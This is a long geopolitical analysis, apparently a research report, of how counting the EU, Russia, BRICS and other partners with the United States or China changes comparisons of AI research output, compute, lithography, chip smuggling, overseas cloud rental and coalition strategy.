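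Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among its authors. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) gives the example of a paper with five authors, who each receive 20% of the credit. If one of them lists two institutions, each institution gets 10%. Hung and the European Commission also count fractionally.

The choice can change who leads. Suppose the world publishes six papers:

- Paper 1 has one author in France and one in Germany.
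- Paper 2 has one author in France, one in Germany and two in the United States.
- Paper 3 has one author in the United States and three in China.
- Papers 4, 5 and 6 have authors only in China.

| Method | EU | United States | EU and US together | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, adding national totals | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Whole counting, EU as one unit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole counting, EU and US as one unit | – | – | 3 | 4 |
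| Fractional counting | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The American side can come out ahead, level or behind on the same six papers. Fractional credits add up to six however the analyst groups the countries, but whole counting gives a total of seven in the third row because Paper 3 counts for both sides.

Adding national totals inflates the EU's count more than most partners' counts, because the EU has 27 members and, as Ellis notes, they collaborate closely. Ellis doesn't say how Hook credited joint papers. If Hook used whole counting, the total of 19,180 counts some papers two or three times because partners wrote them together, and China's true lead over the partners is larger than 24%. Papers written with China would also count on both sides, and China is the most frequent collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

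### Highly cited papers

ASPI's tracker counts only the 10% of papers that other researchers cite most, and divides the credit fractionally. ASPI lets users treat the EU as one unit or build their own groups of up to five countries. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), in The Strategist, summarises the newest edition, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025. When ASPI ranks countries separately, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies. When ASPI counts the EU as one unit, the EU leads in three. Even if all three came from China's 69, China would still lead in 66.

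Combining the EU's members can also move the United States out of first place. In geoengineering, one of the technologies ASPI added in December 2025, the United States produces more high-impact research than any other country, but the EU as a whole produces more than the United States, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

The effect of adding the EU to the American side varies by AI technology. In natural language processing, China overtook the United States only in the newest edition. The United States led narrowly in the previous edition, which covered four of the same five years, so China's lead is probably small. Adding the EU would almost certainly put the American side ahead.

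Machine learning is much harder for any coalition to lead. ASPI now rates it at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, which means that China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. Every other country therefore produces less than a third of China's output, so no three countries together can match it. Neither AUKUS, which has three members, nor the United States with France and Germany can lead. The United States with all 27 EU members might, but The Strategist does not give the shares needed to tell.

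A technology's monopoly risk rating can depend on whether the EU is counted as a single country. Suppose China has 48% of the high-impact papers in a field, the United States has 15%, and the EU's members have 18% between them, with none above 5%. China's lead over the next country is 3.2 to 1, which meets the threshold for high risk. If the EU is counted as one country, it takes second place and the ratio falls to 2.7 to 1, which is below the threshold. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024) point out in *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* that ratings can change in this way. In that edition, the EU as a unit came first in two of 64 technologies and second in 30.

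ASPI's view of coalitions has become less optimistic. Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023), in *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, wrote that democracies had "the aggregate lead in many technology areas". A year later, Wong Leung and colleagues found that AUKUS matched China in adversarial AI, the study of how to attack and defend AI systems. But they also found that no combination of other countries could match China in autonomous underwater vehicles or hypersonic detection.

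The American side looks stronger when the comparison counts the people who wrote the most-cited papers. Across all 74 technologies, the United States employs the largest share of them, and China and the EU are close to each other in second place. Adding the EU extends a lead that the United States already has.

### Why the EU adds little compute

Europe's research has not led to many AI companies or large models. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes the EU as a global leader in scientific output, but finds that the United States and China dominate patents and venture capital in digital technologies. Stanford HAI lists only two European models among its notable models for 2025, and one is British, so counting the EU adds one model.

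The EU had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In Epoch AI's cluster data, the United States has 75% and China has 15%. Based on these shares, adding the EU to the American side would raise its lead over China from 5:1 to at most 5.3:1. Even if the EU sided with China, the United States would still have at least 3.75 times as much compute as China and the EU combined.

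Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres, including those in the United Kingdom, together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The comparison leaves out small sites and any that their owners have not disclosed.

The EU's AI Gigafactories programme, a public plan for large computing clusters across the bloc, has moved slowly. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Construction had not started on any gigafactory by June 2026.

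The EU looks much stronger relative to China when data centres are counted instead of chips. Germany has 529 data centres and China 449, according to Stanford HAI. The five EU countries among its top 15 (Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Poland) have 1,461 in total, more than three times as many as China. But as Stanford HAI warns, these counts don't reflect the size of each site, and many data centres hold no AI chips. Counting compute by owner would probably reduce the EU's share further, because American companies run much of Europe's cloud.

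### The Dutch position in lithography

Lithography machines project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. To make that light, an EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

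ASML still has no commercial rival in EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. In DUV, ASML competes with the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

Removing the EU from the count would cut the American side's share of the world's supply of new EUV machines from 100% to zero. This would not put China ahead, because China doesn't sell any either. The American side would still lead China in older lithography machines because of Japan's Nikon and Canon.

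Most of what the EU contributes to an EUV machine comes from two members, the Netherlands and Germany. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the lasers. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego developed the light source. A bloc with only those two countries would have nearly everything the EU contributes, but it would still need the American parts.

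The Dutch government controls where the machines go. The EU has a common list of goods that need an export licence because they have both civilian and military uses, but each member state decides whether to grant the licence and can add its own controls. The Netherlands has withheld a licence for EUV sales to China since 2019, under American pressure, and began requiring licences for advanced DUV machines in 2023. Counting the EU as a partner in lithography therefore mainly assumes that the Dutch government will keep these controls.

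### What Brexit did to the EU's total

ITIF scored the United States, China and the EU on AI in 2019 and again in January 2021, before and after the United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020. The EU came third both times, with 23.5 points out of 100 and then 23.3. These scores can't isolate the effect of Brexit, because all three competitors also changed between the two editions. A better test is to compare the EU with and without the United Kingdom in the same year.

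| Measure | EU | United Kingdom | EU with the UK | Share lost without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 (Hook) | 10,055 | 2,747 | 12,802 | 21% |
| Papers in all sciences, 2022 (European Commission) | 18.1% | 3.2% | 21.3% | 15% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Leaving out the United Kingdom reduces the EU's paper count by 15% to 21% but doesn't change its rank. In the first two rows, the EU is behind China and ahead of the United States.

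Brexit affects the comparison only if the bloc includes the EU but not the United Kingdom, as when an analyst adds just the United States and the EU. If that analyst switched from the old EU membership to the new one in 2020, the bloc would lose about a fifth of its European AI papers in a single year because British papers would no longer be counted. Hung uses the current 27 members for the whole period since 2000, so Brexit doesn't explain the fall in the American and EU share.

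Formal EU membership also matters less for research than these totals imply. The United Kingdom rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, as an associate in 2024, so British and EU researchers can again share funding even though analysts count them separately. Australia is negotiating to join the programme.

### Should 27 states count as one?

The case for counting the EU as a single actor is strongest in research and trade. Wong Leung and colleagues treat Horizon Europe, worth €93.5 billion from 2021 to 2027, as a sign that EU members are aligned in science, and suggest that AUKUS and the Quad could learn from it. In trade, the EU can act as one even when its members disagree. In October 2024, ten members voted for tariffs on Chinese electric cars, five voted against, including Germany, and twelve abstained, but the tariffs took effect in all 27 countries.

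EU members make their own security choices about China. Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, and China blocked Lithuanian goods in response. Hungary has a security agreement with Beijing. Members also control their own electricity grids and building permits, which affect how quickly companies can add compute. The United States has also treated members differently, most clearly in the AI Diffusion rule, which split them into two tiers.

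An analyst can work out how many of the 27 members the American side needs to lead China, without assuming that all of them will agree. In the Commission's figures for all sciences, the United States and the United Kingdom trail China by 10.7 percentage points. Germany, Italy, Spain and France, the members with the most papers, would add 10.0 points, so the American side also needs some of the smaller members to take the lead. With all 27 it leads by 7.4 points. It would still lead without Germany and Italy, which have 6.0 points together, but would fall behind if Spain left as well.

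The American side could therefore lose any single EU member and still lead in scientific papers, but without the Netherlands it would lose its supply of EUV machines, even if the other 26 EU governments all supported Washington.

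## What changes when Russia and other partners are counted with China?

Published comparisons rarely explain why they count partners only for the United States. The best argument for doing so is that America's partners supply things its AI companies can't do without, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory, while no state aligned with China supplies anything comparable. China also has just one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea.

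That defence doesn't apply to every list. A total based on Pax Silica signatures includes Chile and Panama, which neither make AI chips nor host much compute. By the same rule, China's total should include the states that signed the Shanghai agreement.

Rhodium's index leaves out China's partners, but adding them makes no meaningful difference. The last column below combines China with every state outside the G7+, including Russia, India, Brazil and the Gulf states. It omits AI models because their scores are not shares of a total.

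| Layer | G7+ | China | China and all states outside the G7+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Energy | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Digital applications and services | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Counting Russia and other partners with China doesn't change which side leads in any of the seven layers. Partners would extend China's lead where it already has one, mostly in energy, and would barely help where it trails.

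### What Russia would add

Russia's best-documented AI compute is in three supercomputers owned by Yandex, the country's leading internet company. They had fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips when they started up in 2021, equal to at most 1,300 H100s. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex and the bank Sber in October 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably seriously damaged all three Yandex machines. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips years. Meduza adds that Russia may fall behind Kazakhstan in AI.

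Russia would struggle to buy replacements. It gets servers with AI chips mainly through parallel imports, goods that traders bring in without the maker's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that these imports, once in the thousands, have fallen sharply. Spending on new Russian data centres should fall by 30% in 2026, to 515 billion roubles, according to CNews' *Капитальные затраты на дата-центры в России рухнут на треть* (2026).

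No public source gives Russia's total compute, but a generous upper limit is 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of China's 1.7 million. This assumes that traders brought in 10,000 servers, each with eight chips as fast as an H100.

The figures for researchers and models also give only upper limits on Russia's share. The G7+ and China together supplied 93% of lead authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, so Russia shares the other 7% with India, Singapore, Switzerland and all other countries. They produced 99% of that year's notable models, so at most about one could have been Russian.

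| Measure | American side | China | Russia | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located compute, in H100-equivalents | 12.3 million (US alone) | 1.7 million | At most 80,000 | At most 1.8 million |
| NeurIPS lead authors, 2025 | 55.8% (G7+) | 37.3% | Under 6% | Under 44% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 65% (G7+) | 34% | At most 1% | At most 35% |
| Electricity generated per year | About 11,000 TWh (G7+) | 10,573 TWh | About 1,200 TWh | About 11,800 TWh |

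Only in the last row, electricity generation, does adding Russia come close to changing which side leads. The G7+ states generate about as much electricity as China, or slightly more, and Russia's output would put the Chinese side clearly ahead. But little of Russia's electricity is available for AI. The Moscow Times reports that Russian AI companies were short of electricity as well as chips even before the strikes.

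Russia also can't legally buy American chips, so it would get less computing from each gigawatt. Its power stations produce about 137 GW on average. If Russia used all of that power for AI and ran Chinese chips at today's efficiency, it would have as much computing power as about 55 GW of data centres with Nvidia chips. Adding China's 110 GW, measured the same way, gives 165 GW, well below the roughly 225 GW that the G7+ could supply in 2030.

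Russia and China have closer political ties than technical ones. At the start of 2025 President Putin told his government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China, and Sber then announced plans for joint research. The clearest exchange so far has been from China to Russia. For example, the Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro language model on Alibaba's Qwen. In AI, Russia uses Chinese technology more than it supplies inputs to China.

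### BRICS, the SCO and the Shanghai agreement

Three wider groupings could be counted as a Chinese bloc. The membership of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) below is as of the start of 2026.

| Grouping | Members | What they do together on AI | Members also in Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa, UAE; Saudi Arabia's status is unclear | Joint statements, including a 2025 call for AI governance led by the United Nations | India, UAE |
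| SCO | Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Mainly security cooperation, with Chinese proposals for joint work on AI applications | India, Kazakhstan |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states that signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | A planned platform for cooperation on innovation | Kazakhstan, Singapore |

None of the three obliges its members to share chips, data centres or researchers. BRICS and the SCO would not fill China's main gaps either, because no member other than China makes leading-edge chips and none makes EUV machines.

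Some BRICS members are also rivals, and counting India's engineers with China because both countries belong to the group would be hard to defend. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology.

An analyst still has to decide how to count the overlapping states. The table compares five ways of counting them on two measures. The first is Stanford HAI's count of AI papers in 2024, with the United States and Europe on the American side and India as the overlapping state. The second is compute counted by where it is located, with India's 38,231 government-funded processors and a generous estimate of 470,000 H100-equivalents for the UAE.

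| Treatment of the overlapping states | AI papers, American side and China | Difference in points | Ratio of US-side compute to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States | 25.9% and 17.8% | +8.1 | 7.5 |
| With China | 18.3% and 25.4% | −7.1 | 5.6 |
| Half to each side | 22.1% and 21.6% | +0.5 | 6.4 |
| In full on both sides | 25.9% and 25.4% | +0.5 | 5.8 |
| Left out | 18.3% and 17.8% | +0.5 | 7.2 |

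Which side publishes more papers depends only on how India is counted, at least among papers whose location Stanford HAI could identify, but no way of counting these states comes close to overturning the American lead in compute. The difference between the sides is the same whether a state is left out, split evenly between them or counted in full on both, because each method adds equal amounts to both sides. The ratio does change, so an analyst who splits India or the UAE should not present the smaller ratio as evidence that China is catching up.

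Leaving out the overlapping states is the best default when comparing blocs. For compute, it is better to count chips by who uses them. The UAE's chips would then count mostly toward the American and Emirati companies that run them, regardless of the country's diplomatic ties.

### Smuggling brings in more compute than Russia could

Chinese companies have obtained far more compute from abroad than Russia could offer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and more than eight times the upper limit for Russia.

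Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. One estimate used court cases and press investigations into chips that went missing outside China, and its median was about 530,000. The other used reports on sellers inside China and came to about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of them in court.

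China's legal imports and domestic production come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents on the same basis. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the country's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. Adding 660,000 to the 1.7 million estimated for China from customs-based shares would probably count many smuggled chips twice, because the 1.7 million is already well above 1.2 million.

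Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded about $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. The $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American prosecution so far contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of the median estimate.

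The trade seems to have grown in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates it at about $11 billion or more for the year, based on public trade statistics for Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries. At the same price as before, that would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents.

Mismatched records are weak evidence by themselves. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, whereas China records the country that made it, so a server that travels through Malaysia creates a mismatch even if every step is legal. Prices are stronger evidence, because Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The $11 billion may still include some ordinary servers, which share a customs code with AI servers.

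### How much compute does China rent abroad?

Chinese firms probably get even more compute by renting chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* breaks the total down by source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
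| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

In a separate article, ChinaTalk estimated almost the same total from the computing needs of Chinese AI models. The rented share is the least certain part, because the big American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

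King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reports that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, so China can't be renting more than that. Press reports and company statements account for about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The best current estimate is therefore about 1 million.

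Including rented chips changes the comparison more than adding any of China's political partners. China has about 1.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips, so everyone else has ten times as much. If Chinese firms use another 1 million abroad, moving that million from the other side's total to China's lowers the ratio to 6. Adding Russia's 80,000 instead would lower it only to about 9.6. Chinese users would need to rent more than 8 million, which is close to the whole rental market, to have half the world's compute.

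Lists of states miss the computing power that Chinese firms lease from foreign companies. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent will use 6,000 of Nscale's Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). An analyst who counts chips by owner would add those 6,000 to the G7+ total, even though they are in Indonesia and a Chinese firm will use them.

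Malaysia hosts much of this business. The Chinese magazine Caijing reports in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* that contracted data centre capacity in the state of Johor rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW. Some of that capacity is unfinished, and non-Chinese customers use part of it. Counting Malaysia with China, for example because it is a BRICS partner, would therefore be as misleading as counting it with the United States.

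People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But that delay should matter little, because training requires fast connections mainly between chips in the same data centre. Rented compute may be useful to Chinese developers out of proportion to its share, since much of it comes from newer chips than they can legally buy.

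### What the November 2026 rule could change

Until November 2026, most of this renting was legal. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The department's export control bureau announced the rule as a way to stop companies from using third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

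The threshold is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so one data centre, or several linked ones, would reach the threshold with about 760 H100s. Tencent's chips in Indonesia total about 20 times the threshold.

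Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It covers Singapore even though Singapore is a member of Pax Silica and most companies there could previously buy without a licence.

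The rule may shift some renting to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this, and supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would cover American ones too. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If they did, the total compute located in the United States would rise even though the users were Chinese.

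Rhodium Group has modelled how enforcement could change the ratio of all compute in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they smuggle and rent. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage would fall from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, depending on China's own chip production. By comparison, adding every other country to the American side raises its lead in compute counted by location only from 7.2 to 9 times.

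### Can China do without partners?

China might not need a bloc if it could supply everything itself. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to build every layer of AI, from chips to applications. The country has the space and power to do much of this alone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centres in China, against 15 GW in the rest of Asia and the Pacific and 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that allied export controls have sped up China's push to make its own chips.

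But China has not yet achieved self-supply in chips, the layer that limits it most. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provide only about a third of China's compute. The Institute for Progress expects little change soon, with American-designed chips providing about 65% in 2027. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and uses the company's own chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's chips also depend on foreign memory and on factories that use many foreign tools.

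Goujon and colleagues argue that China also depends on foreign markets for its strength in devices and network equipment, and that common security standards across the G7+ could leave Chinese factories with excess capacity. States in BRICS or the SCO could buy some of what those factories make, which is the best reason to count them with China in a comparison of markets. But they can't replace Nvidia, ASML or the Korean memory makers, which are all based in states counted on the American side.

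## Do the membership lists decide the strategic conclusion?

Some strategists argue that the United States needs a coalition to keep up with China, while others treat AI as a contest between two countries. Some arguments for either conclusion depend more than others on which states are counted, and even a long list may leave out the states that matter most to the argument.

### Allied scale depends more on Europe than on India

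Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, made the best-known case for a coalition in a Foreign Affairs essay in April 2025. According to the magazine's summary (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they argue that Washington underestimates China and that only a new approach to alliances can offset Beijing's main advantage, which is scale. They propose "allied scale", in which the United States and its partners pool their capacity.

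Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China* lists the partners as the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Together with the United States, they have more than twice China's GDP, adjusted for local prices, and about half of world manufacturing, compared with China's third. These totals measure overall economic size, so they are weak evidence of strength in chips or compute.

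The first half of the argument, that America cannot match China alone, does not depend on which partners are counted. Doshi told ChinaTalk that the United States has 15% of world manufacturing and China nearly 32%. The second half, that a coalition can match China, relies on the partners' 35 percentage points. The coalition leads by about 17 points, so it would still be well ahead without India, which makes only about 3% of the world's manufactured goods. Without the EU, which makes roughly a sixth, the two sides would be about level.

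India matters more to the GDP figure, because its economy is about two-fifths the size of China's at local prices. Leaving India out would lower the coalition's advantage from more than 2 to 1 to more than 1.6 to 1. Counting India on China's side would lower it to a little over 1.1 to 1, if the starting ratio were exactly 2 to 1.

CNAS (2026) published testimony that calls closer alignment with India "essential" to allied scale. Today's manufacturing figures don't justify the word "essential", but forecasts might. Doshi cites a UN projection that China will have about 40% of world manufacturing by 2030 and the United States 11%. Even if the partners kept their entire 35% share, the coalition would lead by only six percentage points. It would then fall behind China if it lost India, Mexico and South Korea.

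### Rhodium's list has the suppliers but not the customers

Goujon and colleagues make a similar argument about AI: "The US cannot match China's scale alone; only a coalition can." They chose the 37 states of the G7+ because they believe each has strong geopolitical and economic incentives to align with the United States on supply chains. That reason does not clearly exclude India, which they describe elsewhere as increasingly aligning with suppliers outside China.

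The contested members matter less to some of Rhodium's results than to others. In connectivity, the layer where counting partners puts the American side ahead, the bloc's main makers of mobile radio equipment are Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. All three countries are on every complete list of American partners, so dropping Mexico, Israel and Taiwan would not remove these suppliers. In leading-edge chips, however, dropping Taiwan would remove most of the bloc's capacity.

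Demand is a harder problem. China has 1 billion 5G subscribers, while all 37 G7+ states together have about 700 million. By 2030, Goujon and colleagues expect countries outside both blocs to have 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions, more than China and the G7+ combined. To match China in users, a coalition therefore has to win customers in countries that are not on the list, such as India and Indonesia. It can do better in spending than in user numbers, because its users are richer on average.

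### An entente needs chokepoints

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The members would secure their supply chain, expand quickly and deny rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use their lead in AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei hoped more and more states would accept the offer, until even the holdouts preferred to join.

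He did not name the members, and the plan needs two different lists. The inner group must include the Netherlands and Japan to deny equipment to China, and it also needs Taiwan and South Korea to make its own chips. All four pass the usual tests of democracy. India and the Gulf states could stay outside the inner group, among the countries that receive benefits, without much effect on its lead in compute or its control of equipment.

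Which states count as democracies therefore matters more for who has a say in the entente than for whether the entente would be ahead. Removing India changes little, but the strategy could fail if the Dutch government stopped restricting exports, even if the Netherlands remained a democracy and an American ally.

### A two-country race with six partners

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race". The bank's geopolitics centre compares the United States with China in seven areas, including hardware, models, finance and energy, and concludes that the United States has a meaningful but fragile overall lead. The comparison relies on its authors' judgement and has no formula that outsiders could rerun with a different set of countries.

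On some measures, the United States is so far ahead of China that it leads whichever other states are counted. In 2025, American companies received 75% of the world's venture capital investment in AI, and Chinese companies received 5%.

The United States has 53.7 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity and China has 31.9 GW. The American figure is about 44% of the world total, so a large enough group of other states could in theory exceed it. But China's group would need to include the EU, Japan, South Korea and India to reach 54.0 GW, and no sensible list would put all of them with China.

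The two-country label works less well for hardware, which JPMorganChase calls the clearest American advantage. It concedes that this advantage "is not America's alone" and names Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom as leaders in parts of the supply chain. Excluding those six countries removes most of the hardware lead. The label fits who builds the leading models and owns most of the compute, but applying it to chipmaking credits the United States with factories in other countries.

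### What Rhodium's 2035 scenarios assume

Goujon and colleagues also imagine two futures for 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its partners agree on security standards, open their markets to one another and respond together to Chinese economic pressure. In "Game Over", the United States alienates its partners, governments build separate national systems, and China becomes the cheap and reliable supplier to much of the world.

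The table gives the scores for each layer on Rhodium's scale of 0 to 4, with the G7+ first and China second.

| Layer | Winning | Game Over | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 1.3 and 2.5 | 0.3 and 3.0 | China in both |
| Energy | 1.8 and 1.6 | 0.8 and 2.6 | Changes |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 and 0.6 | 2.2 and 1.8 | G7+ in both |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.4 and 0.6 | 2.6 and 1.4 | G7+ in both |
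| AI models | 3.4 and 1.8 | 2.7 and 3.1 | Changes |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 2.6 and 1.4 | 1.7 and 2.3 | Changes |
| Connected devices | 1.7 and 1.9 | 0.7 and 2.8 | China in both |
| Digital applications and services | 3.5 and 0.5 | 2.6 and 1.3 | G7+ in both |

The same side leads in five of the eight layers whether the coalition succeeds or fails. The G7+ leads in chips, cloud and applications, and China leads in raw materials and devices.

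The "Game Over" scores, however, still combine the G7+ members, although in that scenario they no longer work together and the United States has left Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely to defend themselves. The G7+ score of 2.2 in semiconductors reflects factories that these countries still own but that the United States may not be able to rely on. The American score without partners is 0.7 today, and if it stayed there, China would lead the United States by more than a point. Scoring the members separately would fit the scenario better and make the failure look worse.

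The scenarios also differ in ways other than cooperation. In "Winning," the United States speeds up its own permits and grid connections, China's chip industry progresses slowly, and the American lead in compute grows at an accelerating pace. In "Game Over," Congress is gridlocked and China makes major breakthroughs in chipmaking tools. Cooperation might influence all of these, but some, such as American permitting reform, could happen without it.

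Goujon and colleagues base some scores on market shares they chose themselves. For "Game Over", they set China's share of leading-edge capacity at 25%, up from 7% today, and split memory production equally between China and the G7+. They are also inconsistent about lithography, giving China "EUV-class capability" by 2035 in the main text but writing in the appendix that a lack of EUV machines still holds it back.

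To isolate the effect of the coalition, the paper would need at least four scenarios: slow and fast Chinese progress, each with and without cooperation. It calls its two futures a choice rather than predictions, which is fair. But the gap between them reflects good and bad luck in many areas as well as the value of partners.

### The partner list that is missing

One chart in the "Winning" scenario uses the United States and its "priority partners" instead of the G7+. It compares markets for mobile radio equipment in 2035. The US market alone would be smaller than China's, but the combined market of the United States and these partners would be larger. According to a note, the partners "include countries listed in Table 9".

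The published report has no Table 9. Its tables are numbered 1 to 8, with 3 missing. The text refers to Tables 5 to 8 as Tables 11 to 14. The same shift of six would make Table 9 the missing Table 3, so the list probably existed in a draft and was dropped during editing.

The omission matters because this chart is the most direct test of whether a coalition can match China's market. Goujon and colleagues estimate each country's market by dividing regional spending according to GDP and then applying forecasts of economic growth, so a large, growing economy adds a lot. In their separate chart of national markets, India ranks third, behind China and the United States. If India is a priority partner, the coalition that beats China is larger than the one they score everywhere else. Readers cannot tell whether India is included, or whether the result holds without it.

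### Is the conclusion built in?

A critic could say that these authors find friendly states valuable only because they count many states as friendly and add up what those states own. This criticism has some merit. Whenever China holds less than half of the world total, a coalition with a larger share exists on paper, so finding one is unsurprising. China has 32% of manufacturing, for example, which leaves 68% from which an analyst can assemble a larger coalition.

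The reply is that policymakers need to know what a coalition could do before they try to build it. Alliances have also decided earlier rivalries. A CSIS (2025) analysis of the Indo-Pacific uses the two world wars as its main example, arguing that the Allies' combined production and technology made victory "all but inevitable". A comparison of only Britain and Germany would have missed that combined strength.

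But the sides in those wars are obvious only in hindsight. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with raw materials until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and then became one of the most important Allies. An analyst comparing the two sides in 1940 could have measured Soviet steel production perfectly and still counted it toward the wrong side.

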